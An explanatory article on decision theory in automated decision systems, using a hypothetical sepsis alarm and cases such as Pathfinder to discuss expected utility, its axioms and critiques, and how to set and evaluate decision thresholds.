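# Decision theory in automated decision-making systems and its limits in deployment

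## What a decision model contains and why automation needs one

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The usual method is to assign each possible outcome a probability and a value, then take the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. The mathematics of probability goes back to Pascal, Fermat and Bernoulli, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known modern formulation of decision theory in 1944. Computers now make very large numbers of choices under uncertainty.

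An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions by a fixed or learned procedure, with or without a person confirming them. Such systems raise alarms about hospital patients, steer aircraft away from each other and rank candidates for organ transplants. Some compute expected values explicitly. Others follow a rule that someone adjusted until it looked right, which still relies on probabilities and values that nobody has written down.

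### The parts of the model

A hypothetical hospital system monitors patient records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, it can take one of two *actions*, starting treatment or waiting. The *states* are the facts that affect the result but that the system cannot see when it chooses, in this case whether the patient has sepsis. An action and a state together produce an *outcome*, such as a missed case. A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a state is. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and a *loss* is a utility with the sign reversed, which is often more convenient in medicine and engineering. A *decision model* is the written list of all of these. Suppose the hospital settles on the following losses.

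| | Patient has sepsis | Patient does not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 |

A zero in the table means that the other action would have done no better, so the table counts only avoidable harm. A sepsis patient who gets prompt treatment may still be ill, even though the entry for that case is zero.

The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

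EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* runs over the states, P(*s*) is the probability of each, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome that *a* produces in that state. (If the action itself alters the chances, P(*s*) becomes the probability of *s* given *a*.) For a patient with a 0.2 probability of sepsis, treating has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The system should treat, even though four in five such patients do not have sepsis. At a probability of 0.05, the expected losses are 0.95 for treating and 0.45 for waiting, so the system should wait. Maximising expected utility therefore differs from acting on the most likely state, which would mean waiting in both cases.

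*Regret* is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available. It can be measured against the probabilities or against the true state. Waiting when the probability of sepsis is 0.2 has a regret of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 by the first measure. By the second, it has a regret of 9 if the patient turns out to have sepsis and 0 if not. The second measure mixes the quality of the choice with luck. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 1988, separates good decisions from good outcomes because a sound choice can end badly and a foolish one can end well. Anyone who audits an automated system by its worst cases alone will confuse the quality of its decisions with the quality of their outcomes.

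A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation an automated system may encounter, such as "treat if the probability is 0.2 or more". The system's builders choose the policy, which then determines each action.

Utilities need more structure than a ranking. Everyone might agree that a missed case is worse than needless treatment, which is worse than a correct decision. Changing the 9 in the table to a 2 would preserve that ranking but could change the choice. At a probability of 0.2, waiting would then have an expected loss of 0.4 and would beat treating. The standard way to fix the distances between outcomes is to ask about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised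 until the lottery is as attractive as going to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, so utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for the three cities carry the same information as 1, 4 and 5. Two travellers who give identical answers may still care to very different degrees, so the scale alone does not justify adding or comparing utilities across people. A hospital that applies one loss table to all its patients therefore makes a further assumption.

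The probabilities in a decision model can be interpreted in two ways. On the frequency view, a probability is a property of a population of similar events, such as the share of heads in a long run of tosses. On the subjective view, it is a degree of belief based on what the assessor knows, which the assessor revises as new evidence arrives. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 introduction for AI researchers by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, favours the subjective view because most real decisions involve at least some events for which nobody has data, or for which data would cost too much to collect.

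### Why a program needs its trade-offs on paper

A doctor who decides case by case can weigh a missed infection more heavily for a frail patient than for a robust one without putting a number on either. A program can vary the trade-off this way only if someone builds it to. Otherwise it applies the same trade-off to every record, and repeats even a slight error in that trade-off in every decision.

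A system without explicit utilities still assumes some. Suppose the hospital buys one that has no loss table and sounds the alarm at a probability of 0.5 or more. The cut-off should be the probability at which treating and waiting are equally good. That probability is 0.5 only if a missed case is exactly as bad as a needless treatment, which perhaps nobody at the hospital believes. Under the 9-to-1 table, a patient at 0.4 faces an expected loss of 3.6 from waiting and 0.6 from treatment, yet the alarm does not sound.

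Once the table is written down, a nurse or a patients' group can dispute the 9, and an engineer can rerun the choices with other values, which decision analysts call sensitivity analysis. For the patient at 0.2, the dispute matters little, because treating remains the better action for any missed-case loss above 4. Henrion and colleagues recommend deciding whether a detail deserves attention by asking whether it could change the recommended decision. Many people understandably dislike writing down such numbers, above all where lives are at stake, but the program contains them even if nobody writes them down.

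A comparison from the 1980s shows what an explicit decision model can add. Max Henrion and Daniel Cooley's project built two systems for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees and deciding whether to apply fungicide. The rule-based system recommended treatment whenever it found enough evidence of a fungal infection. The other system weighed the price of treatment, the likely damage and the value of a healthy tree, and took somewhat more work to build. In one case it rated the fungicide barely worthwhile, which contradicted the intuition of the expert whose knowledge it contained. The analyst went through the discrepancy with the expert, who then changed his mind. The example covers only one expert and one orchard problem, but a rule alone would have given them no estimates to discuss.

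The expert's change of mind makes sense only if experts can be wrong by their own standards. Decision theory is *normative* in the sense that it sets out which choices are consistent with a given set of beliefs and preferences. *Descriptive* theories are about how people actually choose, and psychologists have found that people depart from the normative standard in systematic ways. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, give the example of physicians who forget how common a disease is when they interpret a patient's signs. A program that copies expert judgment will also copy that mistake.

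A decision model can improve on experts' decisions by combining their own knowledge more consistently. In a study of motorcycle repair, Jayant Kalagnanam and Henrion asked expert mechanics for the cost of testing each component and the probability that it was at fault. They then simulated a simple strategy of always testing next the component with the lowest ratio of cost to probability. Henrion and colleagues report that this strategy found faults at about 20 percent lower expected cost than the sequences the mechanics proposed, and that the advantage remained even when the estimates contained substantial errors.

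However, the standard rests on axioms about preference that some philosophers dispute. It also doesn't specify which outcomes are worth wanting, so a hospital that swapped the 9 and the 1 by mistake could still follow it fully.

### From rules back to probabilities

The earliest diagnostic programs were explicitly probabilistic. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed this approach for medicine in 1959, and by the early 1970s F. T. de Dombal's group had a program for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, compared with 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians. Such programs could run only with drastic simplifications. With 10 possible diseases, any combination of which may be present, and 10 yes-or-no findings, a full probability model needs more than a million separate numbers. If each patient has exactly one disease, and the findings are independent once the disease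 is known, the model needs only 109. Critics doubted that such assumptions would hold in larger domains. Henrion and colleagues add that many of the programs were unpleasant to use and fitted poorly into a doctor's day, so accuracy alone did not win them acceptance.

Researchers turned instead to *expert systems* made of if-then rules. The best known was MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections. Each of its rules had a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 that set how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. Rules were easy to write, but not as easy to add one at a time as they seemed. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of a rule that takes peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, as evidence for appendicitis. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely. That would explain the peritonitis, so peritonitis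 becomes more probable while appendicitis becomes less so. A rule that always adds the same amount of belief cannot represent this. MYCIN also ignored how common each infection was, in effect treating them all as equally common.

*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed these problems and argued for returning to decision theory with better tools. One such tool was the *belief network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows marking the dependencies among them. It lets a modeller assume independence only where that is reasonable.

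An *influence diagram* adds decisions and utility to a belief network. Rectangles stand for decisions, circles for uncertain quantities, double circles for quantities fully determined by others, and a diamond for utility. An arrow into a circle or the diamond marks an influence, while an arrow into a rectangle shows what the decision-maker will know when choosing. For the sepsis system, one circle holds the patient's true condition and another the vital signs, with an arrow from the first to the second. The treatment rectangle has an arrow from the vital signs but not from the true condition, because the system never observes the true condition. Both treatment and true condition point to the diamond, which holds the loss table.

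Henrion and colleagues draw a larger diagram for coronary bypass surgery. It has two decisions, whether to image the arteries and whether to operate, and the diamond combines length of life, quality of life and cost. Modellers can agree on the arrows with a doctor before assigning any numbers. They can also record each dependence in the direction an expert finds natural, usually from disease to symptom, and then use Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability of the disease given the symptom.

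### Pathfinder

The fullest early test of these ideas was Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue viewed under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983. The task was hard because it involved more than 60 diseases and over 100 visible features. For some diseases, specialists had to correct general pathologists' diagnoses in as many as 65 percent of cases.

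The first version used logical rules and annoyed its expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, with irrelevant questions. The second combined evidence by a method loosely derived from the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. The team then switched to Bayes's theorem with the independence assumption, without telling Nathwani. "What did you do to the program?" he asked after a few cases. "This is fantastic!" In a later formal comparison, Heckerman found that the Bayesian version reached the same diagnosis as the expert standard in 17 of 24 cases and the Dempster–Shafer version in 12. The Bayesian version did not match the standard in more cases when it used utilities to choose a diagnosis instead of naming the most probable disease.

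*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) then compared that simple Bayesian design, Pathfinder 1, with Pathfinder 2, whose belief network represented the dependencies among features. A community pathologist entered the features she saw in 53 referred cases. For each case, Nathwani read her list and gave his own probabilities for the diseases, which served as the gold standard.

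The evaluation also needed a utility for every pairing of a true disease with a diagnosis, around 3,600 in all. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook cut this to 1,296, and breaking those utilities into components meant that most did not have to be assessed individually. The unit was the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. For grave errors, Nathwani imagined having the disease and receiving the wrong diagnosis, then named the risk of instant, painless death he would accept from a pill that otherwise cured him. For minor errors, he named a sum of money, which the team converted at $20 per micromort, so paying $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics equaled 5 micromorts. The 1988 comparison had used $10 per micromort for the project's expert, which suggests that such numbers are not very firm.

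The score for each case was regret under the gold-standard probabilities, which Heckerman and Nathwani call inferential loss. Pathfinder 1 agreed with the gold-standard diagnosis in 47 cases and Pathfinder 2 in 50, but the mean loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16. Spread over the disagreements alone, that is about 3,000 micromorts per error for the older system and under 300 for the newer one, a difference that counting correct answers does not show. At $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth roughly $6,000 a case to the patient, and the 40 or so extra hours of construction would have paid for themselves after three cases.

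These figures depend on a handful of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08). Nathwani had supplied the system's probabilities, its utilities and the gold standard, so the experiment measured how well Pathfinder reproduced his judgment from a list of features, not how often the patient had the disease it named. The team had considered using the true disease as the standard, but the community pathologist's misreadings of the slides were enough to hide any difference between the two versions.

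In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version of Pathfinder, called Intellipath, and by 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it. It ranked diseases by probability and suggested which feature to examine next. The team did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis, although the calculation was ready, and left that decision to the doctors and the patient. For example, a patient might have a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Treating the cancer at once means chemotherapy and probable sterility, which would be needless if the patient doesn't have it, while waiting lowers the chance of survival if the patient does. Heckerman and colleagues found that replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the recommended diagnosis but hardly changed the advice on what to examine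 next.

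## Why maximise expected utility, and whether the arguments hold for machines

Pathfinder's loss scores and the choices from the sepsis table both rest on probability-weighted averages. A hospital could instead use the same numbers to pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which under the 9-to-1 table means treating everyone, or it could give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. So the averaging needs a defence. Decision theorists have several, mostly written for a single human chooser, whereas a deployed program makes the same kind of choice thousands of times with the same code.

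### Four axioms and a theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a few conditions on preferences between lotteries, four in the usual modern version, lead to the expected-utility rule. A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each.

*Completeness* requires the chooser to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. To satisfy this, a transplant service comparing an extra year of life for a 60-year-old with nine extra months for a child must prefer one or judge them equal, and can't answer "we don't know".

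*Transitivity* requires that anyone who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok, and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff better than Amsterdam.

*Continuity* requires that, for any three outcomes ranked by preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This rules out any outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

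*Independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the same possibility is added to both with the same probability. An ambulance dispatcher who prefers to send one crew over another should keep that preference if there is a 30 percent chance that the caller will cancel, regardless of which crew is on its way.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery correctly by its expected utility. In outline, the proof starts with continuity, which makes every outcome exactly as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery serves as the outcome's utility, which is how Bangkok got a utility of 3/4. In a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets the traveller replace Bangkok with its equivalent, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise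 Amsterdam, without making the whole any better or worse. That leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and a larger chance is better.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check confirms that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it cannot show whether a hospital should accept them.

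The theorem also leaves the utilities open, so the hospital that swapped the 9 and the 1 could still satisfy every axiom.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also support less than designers tend to assume. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes standard practice as writing an objective function, which scores how well a system meets its goals, and then making the system maximise the expected score. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices among gambles when their expected value is maximised. A person who takes £100 for certain over a 50 percent chance of £300 may satisfy every axiom, with the second and third hundred pounds adding less utility than the first. A program that maximises expected pounds must take the gamble. The axioms justify maximising an expected score only if the score already reflects the attitude to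 risk that people want the program to have.

Auditing a system against the axioms also requires deciding which outcomes count as different. Suppose a program ranks patient A above B, B above C and C above A. A defender could argue that "treating A when B is the alternative" and "treating A when C is the alternative" are different outcomes, which removes the cycle. If outcomes are described this finely, no behaviour breaks the axioms. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if something about them justifies preferring one to the other. An auditor should fix the list of outcomes before examining the system's logs.

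### Savage's addition

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel, which hospitals rarely have. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. If someone would rather receive a prize when event E happens than the same prize when event F happens, they consider E more likely. Savage's axioms require such comparisons to be consistent. For instance, changing the prize must not reverse them. He proved that preferences satisfying the axioms fit exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility function whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

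The same method can reveal the probabilities implicit in a program's choices. If the losses are the same for two patients and the program gives the last free bed to one of them, it is acting as if that patient is more likely to have sepsis. However, a program can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still give a probability of 0.9 to events that happen one time in ten.

The proof also requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. A more practical problem is that the list of states must be complete. If nobody listed "the sensor has come loose", the program has no probability for it. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, concludes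 that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow applications, or "small worlds". That seems too strong, because engineers can use the theory elsewhere, though the list of states will limit how good the recommendations are.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is that cyclic preferences cost money. A purchasing program has cyclic preferences if it prefers contract B to A, C to B and A to C.

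1. The program holds A and swaps it for B.
2. It swaps B for C.
3. It strictly prefers A to C, so it pays $50 to swap C for A.

It now has the contract it started with and $50 less, and its preferences allow another round.

A program that gives each option a single score and picks the highest cannot rank options in a cycle, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Cycles can appear when software compares options in pairs and combines several models by vote. Suppose one model ranks three contracts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The vote then places A above B, B above C and C above A, each by two to one, although each model's own ranking is consistent.

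The harm a preference cycle does depends on where the system is used. A purchasing or trading program deals with people who would profit from the cycle, while a sepsis alarm has no trading partner. The argument also doesn't justify all of expected utility theory. An agent that violates continuity doesn't face a certain loss, but it will pay the same amount to avoid smaller and smaller risks.

Small steps can cause a similar problem without any trading partner. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone wired to a pain-inducing device with settings from 0 to 1,000, who receives $10,000 for each step up. No single step makes a noticeable difference to the pain, so each seems worth taking, but the last setting is agony that no money could make up for. A company that approves every software update because a test finds no harm compared with the previous version could similarly end up with software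 much worse than the original, so it should also compare each update with the original.

### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald approached the problem by requiring only that a decision rule not be *dominated*, without any axioms about preference. A rule is dominated if another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

Suppose the sepsis program relies on a blood test that comes back low, medium or high. The probabilities of these results are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for patients with sepsis, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for patients without it. With the 9-to-1 losses, four possible rules compare as follows.

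| Rule | Expected loss, sepsis | Expected loss, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 9 | 0 |
| Treat on a high result | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Treat on a medium or high result | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 1 |

None of these dominates another. Suppose, though, that half the wards treat only on a high result and the other half treat everybody. If patients are spread evenly across the wards, the average losses for the two groups of patients are 1.8 and 0.55. Treating on a medium or high result in every ward would give both groups a lower average loss. The mixed approach does worse because the same two harms are traded off at different rates in different wards.

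Wald proved that, with a finite number of states and some technical conditions, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. With infinitely many states, some undominated rules are only limits of such rules. With two states, each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two states. The rules and their random mixtures fill a convex shape, and the undominated rules lie on its lower-left edge. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side of it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. For example, treating on a medium or high result is best if the probability of sepsis before the test is between 0.1 and 0.4.

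The theorem doesn't require those probabilities to be accurate. Treating everybody is undominated because no rule does better for patients who have sepsis. In a ward where 2 percent of patients have sepsis, treating on a medium or high result gives an average loss of 0.41 per patient, and treating only on a high result gives 0.17, yet both rules pass Wald's test. The theorem gives a hospital a good reason to use one loss table throughout, but the hospital still has to find out how common sepsis is.

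### The long run and the shared error

A hospital manager may care more about total losses than about axioms. By the law of large numbers, if a program makes many similar, independent decisions, its average loss is very likely to be close to the expected loss, so the policy with the lowest expected loss will almost certainly have the lowest total. This argument looks better suited to machines than to people. Critics usually object that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, but that objection hardly applies to a program that screens patients all day.

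However, the decisions have to be largely independent. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss from one decision, a measure of how much it varies. Over *n* independent decisions, the average loss has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. If every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, this becomes

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term under the root shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. With 10,000 decisions and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is about ten times what it would be if the decisions were independent. The average varies as much as an average of about 99 independent decisions, and adding a million more decisions would barely reduce that variation.

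Copies of one model share every flaw, whereas doctors share only some of their mistakes. If a laboratory changes its equipment and the readings shift, the model will misread every patient in the same direction from then on. Losses from a repeated fault can mount quickly. In 2012, Knight Capital deployed faulty order-routing software that sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fault was in the code rather than in a probability estimate, but its effects also failed to average out over many orders.

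A case from Thoma shows how repetition can even make things worse if the estimated probabilities are slightly wrong. An automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Over 1,000 such calls, always gambling would save about 1,500 people instead of 1,000, and with independent outcomes it would almost never save fewer. Thoma also considers a 34 percent chance, where the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Gambling would then save more people only about two times in three over 1,000 calls, though almost certainly over 100,000. But if the centre's model is slightly too optimistic and the true chance is 32 percent, gambling saves 0.96 people per call on average, and over 100,000 calls it would almost certainly save fewer people than always choosing the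 certain rescue.

The long-run argument also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the individual losses. A hundred missed infections in one week may overwhelm a hospital that could have coped with the same number over a year. Similarly, insurers and casinos have to hold reserves because a bad run can bankrupt them before their results average out.

Each patient or passenger experiences a single outcome rather than the average. Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk therefore depends on whose behalf a system acts. Someone making a single rescue decision could choose to save one life for certain over a gamble that would save more on average, without being irrational or immoral. A designer or regulator who sets the policy for every rescue centre should look at the total, and Thoma concludes that only risk neutrality is reasonable for them. In *How should artificial agents make risky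 choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), Thoma adds that a designer of self-driving cars can also ask which driving styles are safest together, while an individual has to take the behaviour of other cars as given. The case for maximising expected utility is therefore stronger for whoever controls the whole fleet, who is also the most exposed to an error shared across it.

### The Allais choices

Independence is probably the most disputed axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In one version, someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

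| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because both are long shots and D pays far more. The two choices differ only in the last column, where the two options in each choice pay the same. Let the utilities of $500 million, $100 million and nothing be *x*, *y* and *z*. A has a higher expected utility than B exactly when 0.11*y* is greater than 0.10*x* + 0.01*z*. The same condition determines whether C has a higher expected utility than D, so no utilities can produce both preferences.

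The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* (2013) allows them. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* is a function expressing the chooser's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain gains count for less.

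If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 100 and 150, ordinary expected utility is 100 for A, 104 for B, 11 for C and 15 for D, so B ranks above A and D above C. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A is worth 100, B is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 50 = 98.51, C is worth 1.21 and D is worth 1.5. A now ranks above B while D still ranks above C, which matches the preferences Allais described.

Savage replied that people who choose A and D are making a mistake. Other defenders of expected utility include regret in the description of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $100 million causes regret that losing a long shot does not, so the two zeros in the table may have different utilities. Software feels no regret, but its users may, and designers who think this matters can include it in the loss table.

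Another objection concerns programs that reconsider as information arrives. Suppose a program with the squared risk function has chosen A, then learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11 and can change its choice. It can keep a certain $100 million, worth 100, or switch to a 10 in 11 chance of $500 million, now worth about 124. It switches, and so ends up with B, which it originally ranked below A. To prevent this, it would give up almost 1.5 units of utility in advance to avoid the information. A program that maximises expected utility never gives up utility to avoid free information. Buchak defends making this sacrifice, and some other critics of independence recommend sticking to the original plan. It is hard to see why a person should act against their present preference to follow an old plan, but an engineer can fix a program's policy in advance.

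The drawback of caution is clearer in Thoma's rescue case. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50 percent chance of saving three people is worth only 0.75 of a life, so the centre would always choose the certain rescue. Over 1,000 calls, it would save about 500 fewer lives than if it always took the gamble. Buchak's theory may well be right about what an individual is permitted to choose, but such caution seems a poor policy for a centre whose estimates are sound.

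### Comparisons nobody can make

Completeness may cause designers more trouble than independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jane, an electrician who has never thought about whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. She isn't indifferent between them, because adding $100 to the singer's pay wouldn't settle the matter. A hospital committee may likewise never have settled how a missed infection compares with a needless treatment. A car maker may be able to say how many minutes of delay are as bad as a broken leg, but be unwilling to write the answer in a document that a court could read.

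One option is to keep several utility functions and rule out an action only if another does better under all of them. Suppose the committee agrees only that a missed infection is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. Treatment is then better under all the functions when the probability of sepsis is above 0.2, and waiting is better under all of them when it is below 0.05. Between those probabilities, the committee's values don't settle the choice, and the program could refer the patient to a doctor.

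Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), answers the objection that nobody can agree on a utility function by recommending a sensitivity analysis over several. Hullman accepts that decision theory is the wrong tool where nobody can define a correct answer, but adds that critics should then stop grading decisions altogether. Many studies of people working with AI grade participants' decisions without defining what the participants should have been trying to achieve.

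Hullman finds other common objections weaker. Psychologists' evidence that people break the axioms does not count against a normative theory. Although real decision-makers lack time and information, the ideal still provides an upper limit for judging their performance and a way to calculate what extra information would be worth. Hullman answers the complaint that decision theorists claim to know best by pointing out that anyone who judges a decision assumes some goal, whether or not they state it. Hullman also argues that when an algorithm harms a group of people, critics should attack that use of it rather than optimisation in general.

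These replies work well for decision theory as a method of analysis but are less complete as a defence of automation, because an analyst can report five answers from five utility functions, while an alarm must either sound or stay silent. In the comments on Hullman's essay, a reader who accepts decision analysis objects to automating choices such as who should receive health insurance subsidies. Even if the program chose well, the reader wants the people behind the decision to feel responsible for those who lose out. Hullman agrees that feeling responsible matters in professions such as medicine, but expects it to conflict with efficiency and with reducing harm across a population.

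## From probability to action through thresholds, tests and human review

The loss table already determines a cut-off for the sepsis alarm. For a patient with a probability *p* of sepsis, waiting has an expected loss of 9*p* and treating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.1, so the program should treat above 0.1 and wait below it. In general, let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless treatment, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here a missed case. The threshold *t* is then

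*t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so it stays the same if a hospital doubles the value it assigns to each. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, reach the same formula by weighing the harm of needless treatment against the benefit of treating someone who is ill. In the sepsis table, that benefit equals the harm of a missed case because the table counts only avoidable harm.

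The threshold also sets how many needless treatments the hospital accepts for each sepsis patient it treats. At 0.1, it accepts up to nine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery when that probability is above 10 percent. When the developers consulted clinicians in several countries, the thresholds they gave ranged from 5 percent, or 19 needless operations per cancer, to 40 percent, or three needless operations for every two cancers.

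The formula assumes that the estimates are calibrated, so that about one in ten patients with an estimate of 0.1 really has sepsis.

### Why accuracy and AUC cannot set the threshold

Accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right, counts both kinds of error equally, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In a hospital where 3 percent of patients have sepsis, an alarm that never sounds is 97 percent accurate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, illustrate unequal errors with prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and a needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, where more than half of the papers used it.

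The third conference, on health, favoured the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis patients that the system flags, against the share of other patients that it flags. (*Specificity* is the share of those other patients that it does not flag.) The AUC equals the chance that a random sepsis patient has a higher score than a random patient without sepsis. It is 0.5 for a system that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every sepsis patient above every patient without sepsis.

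The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it cannot be used to choose one. It also depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10 percent threshold. They conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

Comparing models by AUC raises a subtler problem. Flores and colleagues draw on David Hand's result that the AUC of a calibrated model reflects its average regret over many thresholds, weighted by how often the model produces each score. Two models can therefore be evaluated under different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms on the same patients, even though the harm from each kind of error does not depend on the model.

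Some researchers choose the cut-off that maximises the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For a calibrated model, that cut-off is close to the share of patients who have the disease. When 3 percent of patients have sepsis, it would be about 0.03, which means accepting 32 needless treatments per case. Neither accuracy nor the Youden index takes the losses into account, so maximising accuracy would set the hospital's threshold far too high, and maximising the Youden index would set it too low.

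### Comparing systems by net benefit

Once a hospital has a threshold, it can compare alarms by their *net benefit*, a measure from a method called decision curve analysis:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, and the last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 0.1, this factor is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out the benefit of finding one case. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the hospital is choosing between two alarms with fixed settings.

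| | Flagged, with sepsis | Flagged, without sepsis | Net benefit per 1,000 at *t* = 0.1 | Net benefit per 1,000 at *t* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm A | 30 | 70 | 22.2 | 27.1 |
| Alarm B | 40 | 210 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Treat everybody | 50 | 950 | −55.6 | 10.4 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alarm A is better under the 9-to-1 losses, but Alarm B is better if a missed case is 24 times as bad as a needless treatment, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.04. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people with different values can each find the best option. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is a rescaled form of regret. At any threshold, the system with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower expected loss.

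Rousson and Zumbrunn used net benefit to test the Youden cut-off on data from the Framingham Heart Study. Their model predicted who would die of coronary heart disease within 30 years in a group of 4,658 people, 30 percent of whom did. The Youden cut-off, 0.306, worked well for a clinician whose own threshold was close to it. As the clinician's threshold moved away from 0.306, the cut-off's net benefit quickly dropped below that of treating everybody or treating nobody.

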